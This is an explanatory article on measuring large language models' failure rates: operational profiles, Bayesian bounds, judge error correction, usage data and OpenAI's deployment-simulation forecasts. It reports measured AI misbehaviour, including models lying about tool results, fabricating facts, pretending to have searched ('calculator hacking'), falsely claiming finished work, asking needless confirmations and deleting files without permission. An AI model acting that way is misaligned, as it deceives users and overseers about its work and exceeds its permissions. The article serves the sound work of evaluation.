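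Adding 300 tests to class 3 brings the bound back to 0.001 for this change. The ten points might instead go to a different class, and the worst case is class 1, where the gain would raise the bound to 0.0023. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in total, keeps the original bound as long as no class gains more than ten points.

Protecting against small errors in the shares of very rare classes takes fewer extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system with 50 such classes and a requirement of 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. Giving each class at least five tests adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 already needed.

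An assessor who knows almost nothing about the profile needs many more tests. Suppose there are five classes and any of them might make up half of use. For 95% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³, each class needs about 1,500 tests, or 7,500 in total. With a known profile, 3,000 would be enough.

### How does HIP-LLM report its uncertainty?

Bishop and Povyakalo's bound uses only the test results and the profile. An assessor may also have relevant knowledge from before the tests, such as how well an earlier version performed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. Combining the prior with the test results gives a *posterior*, an updated distribution for the failure rate.

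The result can depend heavily on the prior when there are few tests. Suppose a system fails three of ten tests. One assessor's prior is equivalent to having already seen one failure and three successes, so the posterior average is 4/14, or about 29%. Another assessor's prior is equivalent to three failures and one success, which gives 6/14, or about 43%. With 300 failures in 1,000 tests, both would get about 30%.

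*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* handles such disagreements with many priors. In its method, HIP-LLM, the assessor gives ranges for four numbers in each domain. Two describe the expected success rate, and two describe how similar the success rates of the domain's subdomains should be. Estimates for subdomains with few tests also draw on results from others in the same domain.

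The researchers tried 160 combinations of the four numbers per domain and calculated a posterior for each. Then, for each possible value of the success rate, they plotted the lowest and highest probability across the posteriors that the rate was below that value. The area between these two curves is the *envelope*. A wide envelope means the conclusion depends strongly on the prior.

Choosing the ranges takes care. In the paper's example, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. The paper represents this by letting a vary from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4, where the expected rate is a/(a + b). These ranges also allow a = 8 and b = 4, which gives 67%, so the envelope would cover more pessimistic views than the assessor holds.

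The profile's weights can be fixed numbers or have probability distributions. In the experiments, the researchers used fixed weights and repeated the calculation with different ones. The envelopes for the three mixes of reading tests were clearly separate for GPT-4o, so uncertainty about the mix mattered more than uncertainty about the prior. The envelopes overlapped strongly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor who isn't sure of the mix could report the outer edges of all the envelopes.

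An envelope or interval can be narrow even when the weights are wrong. The researchers also simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6% and gave HIP-LLM the results of 1,900 tests. With the correct weights, the 90% interval was 54.5% to 61.0%. With weights based on the number of tests in each subdomain, it was 55.3% to 59.4%, over a third narrower. Weights based on test counts emphasize the subdomains with the most results, so they produce a narrow interval even if users have a different mix. Both intervals contained the true rate here, but a narrow interval for the wrong mix could easily miss it.

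### What if the tests are not independent?

All the calculations so far assume independent tests. If the company takes several test documents from the same customer, they may succeed or fail together, and each extra document adds less information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* gives the usual correction, the *design effect*:

1 + ρ(B − 1),

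where B is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

If the company's 400 documents came from 40 customers, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. The tests would give about as much information as 143 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.96 to about 1.6 points.

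Some AI tests have much stronger dependence between questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models tend to get most of a rule's questions right or most of them wrong. The design effect is about 40, and correcting for it widens the interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that even corrected intervals can be too narrow if the tests come from only a few sources.

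Dependence between tests can weaken the evidence even more when no test fails. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the probability of a failure depends on whether the previous test failed. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a pfd of 1% then has a 99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or a million.

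Salako and Zhao considered assessors who think there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively dependent. They calculated the lowest confidence these assessors could have in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises, then falls towards zero. It falls because even a very good system should eventually fail if the tests are independent. After enough passes, it becomes more plausible that something is wrong with the tests, such as demands that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures.

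This worst-case result holds only if the assessor cannot rule out strong dependence. Assessors can reduce that doubt by checking the tests directly, for example by feeding known wrong outputs to the oracle.

### What if the oracle makes mistakes?

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, and these judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge flags 90% of the support assistant's failures but also flags 5% of its correct answers. The measured failure rate would be

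0.90 × 4.35% + 0.05 × 95.65% = 8.7%.

That is twice the true rate. More tests would only narrow the interval around 8.7%, which is the false precision that Zhao warns about.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. People check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate how often it flags failures and how often it flags correct answers. In terms of failure rates, the correction is

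Q = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here it gives (8.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 4.35%.

The correction widens the interval because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose people check 200 failures and 200 correct answers to estimate those rates, and the 400 tests are a simple random sample of use. The standard error of the estimated failure rate would be 1.0 points with a perfect judge, but it is 2.4 points by Lee and colleagues' formula. Even with unlimited tests it would be 1.7 points, mostly because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The company would therefore gain more by having people check more correct answers than by running more tests.

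The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the checked sample and in the tests. A judge might be worse at assessing answers in other languages, so the company should check enough answers in each condition to correct that condition's rate separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostics would not detect bias caused by differences between the checked answers and the test answers.

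Asking the same model to rate an answer repeatedly is a poor substitute for human checks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by the same model provided only as much information as between one and two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

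## Where do the deployment frequencies come from, and whose use do they describe?

The company with the support assistant could count requests in its own logs. Someone weighting test results for a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually has to rely on usage data the provider publishes. The HIP-LLM paper, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, describes OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT as the most comprehensive account of how different groups use it.

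### What do people use ChatGPT for?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified conversations from consumer accounts up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. It also reports that users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

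Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total in about a year. Work messages multiplied by 3.4 in that time, and other messages by eight. A usage-weighted average therefore gave less weight to failures at work while more people were being exposed to them.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly as Signals. The October 2026 release covers July 2024 to September 2026 (OpenAI, 2026, *Signals individual data*). Writing had been the most common use, but its share fell from 34% to 21% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice is now the most common use, at 28.1%, and coding help is down to 4.6%. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

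The mix of uses also varies by country. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

All these shares describe use by people with individual accounts. Signals leaves out companies' accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use. A software firm that used the 4.6% share for coding in its own profile would badly underestimate how much of its use is coding.

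### What do other studies add?

Anthropic (2026) studies the use of its Claude models in a series of reports called the Economic Index. Earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but the June 2026 report used continuous sampling, which showed how much the mix of uses depends on the date. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A profile based on one week in May would have given tax questions far too little weight for mid-April.

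These conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Work conversations produced documents more often (20%) than personal ones did (6%).

Use also has a long tail of rare tasks. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found over 3,000 work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. The others averaged about 0.025% each. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, testers would see a typical task from this tail two or three times, so they would have to merge tasks into broader conditions.

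Anthropic has classified conversations in two ways. Its Clio system, introduced in 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations, group similar summaries and name the groups. This can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but the groups may change from one run to the next. For its later reports, Anthropic also had Claude answer the same set of questions about every conversation. Fixed questions suit an operational profile better because the assessor can use them to label the test cases too.

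Researchers outside the companies can ask users for their data. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of people in the United States agreed to share a year of their ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28. Health was the most common, at about one conversation in ten.

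Work ranked below health on the Rutgers list, so it accounted for less than about a tenth of conversations, while in Signals it accounts for nearly a third of messages. The panel consists of American volunteers, but the definitions also differ. A nurse's question about a drug could count as "health" in a list of subjects and "work" in a classification by purpose. An assessor should therefore check how a category is defined before using its share as a weight.

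### How does a classifier turn messages into shares?

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains how the company produced the first Signals release:

1. Draw about 100,000 messages at random from each month. Leave out users under 18, users who have opted out of model training, deleted conversations and banned accounts.
2. Remove personal details from the text and separate it from the user's account.
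3. Give a language model, gpt-5-mini, the message and up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, cutting each to 5,000 characters. The model chooses a label from a fixed list.
4. Count the labels, weighting the messages so that each day has its true share of the month's traffic.
5. Add a little random noise to the counts, so that nobody can use the results to learn about a particular message.

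The instructions for each label are public. OpenAI has the model label a message as work if the message seems likely to be part of a job. For example, a request to rewrite a complaint to the personnel department counts as work, but a question about whether ice reduces pimples does not.

In a sample of 100,000 messages, a share of 32% has a 95% interval of only about 0.3 percentage points either way, not counting the added noise. Labeling errors can distort the share much more than sampling error does.

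Suppose a company's assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are about health. The classifier recognises 80% of the health questions, but it also labels 5% of the other requests as health:

| Actual topic | Labelled "health" | Labelled "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The measured share of health questions is 12.5%, but the true share is 10%. The same correction that worked for a fallible judge works here, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

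true share = (12.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 10%.

The size and direction of the error depend on how common the topic is. If only 1% of requests were about health, the classifier would label 5.75% as health requests, almost six times the true share. At a true share of 20%, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out, and above that, the measured share would be too low. Rare conditions, some of which may be the dangerous ones, are therefore especially likely to get too much weight.

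Classification errors also make trends look smaller. If health questions grew from 10% to 20% of requests, the measured share would grow from 12.5% to 20%, or by 7.5 points instead of 10.

To make the correction, the company needs the classifier's error rates, which usually come from a small sample that people have labelled. OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, because its researchers do not read private messages. The 2025 study checked its classifiers on 149 conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* on the blog Thoughtful Technologist. If 10% of those conversations were about health, about 134 would be about something else. Seven false alarms among those 134 would suggest a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and eleven would suggest about 8%. Using 8% in the correction would reduce the estimated share of health questions from 10% to about 6%.

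The company can avoid the correction if it defines its conditions by the classifier's labels. Suppose the assistant fails on 8% of health questions and 2% of the rest, so the overall failure rate is 2.6%. Of the requests labelled "health", 5.84% fail, because the group includes easier questions. Of those labelled "other", 2.14% fail. Weighting these rates by the measured shares gives

0.125 × 5.84% + 0.875 × 2.14% = 2.6%,

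which is correct. This works only if the testers draw requests at random from each labelled group. If doctors write the health tests, the failure rate for health will be 8% instead of 5.84%, because it will describe real health questions while the weight describes labelled ones. The result will then be 2.87%.

### What do the logs leave out?

A provider can read a conversation's language, length, time and number of turns from its logs and can infer the topic, but it may not publish all of these. The first Signals release has seven broad topics, which combine 24 narrower ones. "Writing" includes both translation and fiction, and "practical guidance" includes both tutoring and fitness advice, so the demands within a topic may differ greatly in difficulty. The files break topics down by age group or by work status, but not by language or length. An assessor who needed those joint frequencies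 would have only the totals for some factors and nothing for others.

It is harder to tell from a log who the user is. Anthropic matches each session to a task and each task to the occupation that usually performs it. When it surveyed Claude users in April 2026, 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently used Claude for other tasks, such as writing or programming. A manager who asks for code may be less likely than a programmer to notice a mistake in it, but their requests can look the same.

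Logs also contain little information about the stakes. Anthropic classified 42% of translations as work and 44% as personal, but a personal translation might be a song lyric or a letter from a hospital. Logs normally don't record whether the user checked the translation, ignored it or sent it to someone. Assessors need this information to put failures into severity classes. User ratings are an incomplete substitute because, as Zhao points out, recorded feedback may be selective.

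Surveys can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to a sample of up to 20 of each respondent's sessions. It left out people with fewer than five sessions and couldn't control who chose to answer. The linked data therefore describe regular users willing to complete a survey. Occasional users may make different requests.

### Should each request, user, token or hour count equally?

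Suppose an assistant has 100 users. Ninety of them each ask ten questions a week, and the other ten each give it 90 coding tasks. That makes 900 questions and 900 coding tasks. A question takes two minutes and 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). A coding task takes eight minutes and 9,000 tokens. The assistant fails on 1% of questions and 5% of coding tasks. The overall result depends on what the company counts:

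| Unit | Weight of questions | Weight of coding tasks | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 90% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Request | 50% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Hour | 20% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Token | 10% | 90% | 4.6% |

All four results are correct, but they measure different things. The next request has a 3.0% chance of failing, which is the overall failure rate Q if each request counts as a demand. On average, 1.4% of a randomly chosen user's requests fail. Failed requests take up 4.2% of the time people spend with the assistant and 4.6% of the tokens.

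Failure intensity is a separate measure from these. The assistant fails 54 times a week over 150 hours and nine million tokens, so its failure intensity is 0.36 failures per hour, or six per million tokens. The company needs another calculation to find how many users will see at least one failure in a week. If failures are independent, about 10% of the people asking questions will see one, as will 99% of those with coding tasks, which together make up 18.5% of all users.

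The company should therefore decide what it wants to claim before it chooses the weights. To staff a help desk, it needs to know failures per request or per hour. To promise what a typical customer will experience, it needs to give each user equal weight, because otherwise a few heavy users dominate the result. Token weights are useful for estimating how much computing is wasted on failed work, but rarely for anything a customer would notice.

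Published shares also use different units. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and then one message from each, so a conversation of 50 messages counted the same as one of two. For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight, and it warns that some shares differ from the study's for this reason. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, but their share of messages may differ. If they were 55% of users and each sent half as many messages as the others, they would send 38% of messages.

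The meaning of "request" can also vary between products. Anthropic found that a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that did so in Claude Code, its coding tool, had a single human prompt. Counting prompts would give the chat or Cowork conversation 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session, though both produce an article. Counting tokens would also give tasks unequal weights, because conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

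### Does reliability belong to a group of users?

Zhao argues that assessors should state a language model's reliability for specified users and conditions of use, rather than give the model one permanent score. Users differ in their mix of tasks and in what they count as a failure. For example, a tone that suits one company's emails may be unacceptable to another.

People with the same task may phrase it differently. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt's format altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. A topic's share of demands doesn't show which formats people use, so Zhao wants the profile to include how often different wordings and layouts occur within each kind of demand.

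The customer-support example, with its limit of 2.5%, shows how specific such a claim has to be. It covers:

- **Users:** customers of one billing-support service, with a stated operational profile.
- **Demand:** one conversation about a billing dispute, which ends with an answer, a transfer to a person, the customer giving up or a set limit on its length.
- **Failure:** materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false report that the dispute has been resolved.
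- **System:** one version of the service, including its instructions, filters and document search as well as the model.
- **Evidence:** a 95% upper bound on the failure rate that is below 2.5%.

The claim also needs a review date and a list of changes that would require a new assessment.

The average failure rate over all customers could meet the limit while one group's rate was much higher. Suppose 10% of customers have disputes involving several accounts, and 10% of those customers' conversations fail, compared with 1% for everyone else. The overall rate is 1.9%. With enough tests the service would pass, even though the failure rate for customers with these disputes is four times the limit.

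There is still a good case for a population-wide figure. A provider deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator estimating total harm, has to consider all its users. Most individuals don't know their own operational profile and couldn't afford to test the model against it. Separate claims for each group also require much more testing. If 1.8% of tested conversations fail, it takes about 980 conversations to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 2.5%. The same evidence for each of 20 groups would take almost 20,000. Zhao suggests statistical methods that use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones, but these work only as well as the assumption that the groups are similar. And a company that could define the groups after seeing the results could choose the ones that make its product look good.

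A population-wide figure is compatible with Zhao's position as long as the provider specifies the population. "All messages from individual ChatGPT accounts in September 2026" is a specified group, though a very mixed one. The provider could publish the overall figure and the failure rate for each condition, so that users with an unusual mix of conditions can calculate their own rate. It should make separate claims for groups that might reasonably receive a different decision, such as the customers with several accounts.

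### What does weighting look like when exposure is measured?

Road safety researchers have better data on use than most assessors of AI. Driverless taxis record where and when they drive. For human drivers, public agencies estimate miles driven and collect police reports of crashes. Researchers can compare the two groups' crashes per mile, as long as the miles were driven in similar conditions.

Take an invented city where human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving in the centre, so their overall rate is

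0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 crashes per million miles.

A driverless taxi service has 3.0 crashes per million miles, which looks slightly worse. But it does 70% of its driving in the centre. Human drivers with that mix would have

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

Compared with this benchmark, the taxis crash 37.5% less often.

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described an adjustment of this kind in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). They divided counties into small areas and weighted the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This raised the human benchmark in San Francisco, which they also adjusted for time of day.

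The adjusted comparison applies to the places and times in which the taxis already operate. Predicting what would happen if they replaced all the driving in the invented city requires the opposite adjustment, weighting the taxis' crash rates by everyone's miles. Suppose the taxis have 3.6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 1.6 in the suburbs. With the city's mix of driving, their overall rate would be 2.0, or 29% below the human rate of 2.8. That estimate would depend heavily on the suburbs, which account for 80% of the city's driving but only 30% of the taxis' driving.

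## Does testing an AI model on real usage predict its failure rates after release?

OpenAI has compared predicted failure rates with the rates after release. In its method, Deployment Simulation, a new model answers messages that people sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Most of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the rate after release, but one was too low by a factor of 21.

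The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI auditor search the replies for new kinds of failure, and add any it finds to the list.
4. Have a grading model check the replies for each kind of failure on the list. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
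5. After release, use the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results.

This is operational testing, with each demand consisting of one user message and the conversation that led to it. Suppose K of N replies fail. If someone sorted the replies into conditions, with nᵢ replies and kᵢ failures in condition i, then

K/N = Σ (nᵢ/N) × (kᵢ/nᵢ).

The first factor estimates pᵢ and the second estimates qᵢ, so the share of replies that fail estimates the overall failure rate, Q, without anyone having to list the conditions or find their weights. A random sample also reflects how often features such as language and length occur together. But a company with a different operational profile would still need the replies sorted by condition.

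Rare failures are hard to measure with this method, as with all operational testing. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 20 cases, and the 95% interval would run from about 6 to 15 per 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the lowest rate the method could measure in these experiments was one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and use weights to correct for the oversampling.

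### How close were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers left out business accounts, Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover those uses.

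The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved unacceptable content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's results.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release.

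The 60 forecasts cover 20 kinds of failure in each of three releases. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which would mean forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the actual rate was 10. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which failures tend to be common would also get a high correlation.

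The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three of the worse ones. All the rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
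| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

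Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

### Is it better than assuming that nothing changes?

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but it didn't. They scored each forecast by how probable the actual number of failures was under it. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The published rates give a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

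The average depended heavily on a few common failures. The simulation did much better than the baseline on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. It would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. The researchers first registered the wrong GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. Even with that mistake, the simulation's advantage was not statistically significant.

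The simulation beat the baseline on 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Large changes are the ones a company most needs to know about. However, looking only at those 11 categories puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because it forecasts no change and so must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. Nobody can know before release which categories will change that much.

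Assuming that failure rates won't change also gives no way to predict whether a failure will become more or less common. Across the three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes that were at least 1.5-fold.

Old failure rates also cannot reveal a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release, according to a test the researchers ran afterwards. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure. For GPT-5.4, an audit of the 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of failure. A failure occurring in 3 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in that sample, and the researchers assumed the audit would notice anything that frequent.

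### Why don't challenging prompts give the right rates?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include *challenging prompts*, which come from real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. This fault-finding testing helps check whether a known weakness has improved, but it produces far higher failure rates than ordinary use. The last column below divides GPT-5.4's failure rate on these prompts by its failure rate in ordinary use.

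| Kind of failure | Challenging prompts | In use, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor would convert failure rates on the challenging prompts into failure rates in use. Violent content was more than twice as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts, but only an eighth as common in use. The tests found no cases of two kinds of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use.

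Williams and colleagues tried to convert the rates anyway. For each kind of failure, they fitted a line relating test results to rates in use for the three earlier models, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. Each line had only three points, so the forecasts were unlikely to be precise. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the actual rate. The simulation did better than this method on 6 of the 9 kinds of failure that had challenging prompts. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

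In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. These cases include only changes of at least a factor of 1.5, and only four are from GPT-5.4. In three of the six cases the challenging prompts got wrong, both models had a failure rate of zero on the extremism tests, so the tests predicted no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation still did better, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10, but the sample is very small.

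Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose both models fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test set made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one about 1% of the time, though users would see no improvement.

Replaying real conversations doesn't avoid this problem if the tester selects them for their failures. According to *Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's work on destructive behaviour, one test reuses Claude Code sessions in which a model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cuts them off just before that point. The test shows how a model behaves in those dangerous situations. To get a failure rate for all Claude Code use, you would also need to know how often such situations arise and how the model behaves the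 rest of the time.

### Where did the errors come from?

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because people had different conversations with it than with GPT-5.2, or because the test environment did not behave like the real service. The researchers separated the two by running a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own period of use. Three rates can then be compared:

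- A: GPT-5.4 answering messages sent to GPT-5.2, which is the forecast
- B: GPT-5.4 answering messages sent to GPT-5.4
- C: GPT-5.4 in actual use

A and B differ because the conversations changed, and B and C differ because of the test environment. These two errors multiply, since A/C = (A/B) × (B/C), and they can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. The largest, for calculator hacking, was a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service. OpenAI has since changed that software.

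That should make the problem easier to fix than a change in what users ask, but some of it remained. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations still gave a median error of 1.5. Chance could explain only some of the differences. OpenAI therefore compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's rate in use. If the simulation misses half of both models' failures, the ratio of their failure rates is still correct. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its work about 30% less often.

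OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. Some changes are unavoidable while a method is improving, but the forecasts are much less useful if nobody can check them.

The error from changed conversations was small for models released a few months apart, but Williams and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the method would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that failure rates often varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions at the same time. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts.

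The simulation also stops after one reply. A real user might correct the new model, or trust it with a harder task, and the rest of the conversation would then differ from the old one. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

These comparisons would not reveal a mistake that the grader makes in both the simulation and real use. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high.

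### How much accuracy does an outsider lose?

Outside researchers can't see recent ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers shared these conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), both at OpenAI, tested WildChat as a substitute for recent ChatGPT conversations. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

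In the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent conversations. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would fail less often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The loss of accuracy is modest for outsiders, who would otherwise have no estimate because, unlike OpenAI, they don't have the previous model's rates. Individual estimates can be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate.

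One failure in 100,000 replies is a rate of 0.001%, the lowest rate above zero that a sample of this size can show. The true rate must be about 0.003% for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. That figure is 3.0 ÷ 100,000, which is also the upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails. GPT-5.2's rate for extremist content in use was 0.8 per 100,000, so even a perfectly representative sample of 100,000 replies would have a 45% chance of containing none.

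WildChat was much worse at predicting failures linked to tools and longer tasks. For six such kinds, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Few people in 2023 asked chatbots to carry out long tasks, so the old conversations contain little that would provoke these failures.

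Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether the model knew a claim was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 for misleading and similar behaviour, and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly reflect common, ordinary failures. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models, and nobody has compared the other companies' results with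 their models' failure rates in use.

No outside group appears to have repeated either study. Others could replay the public conversations, but only OpenAI has the records needed to check the forecasts for its models.

### Can it work for agents?

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat an employee's task on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

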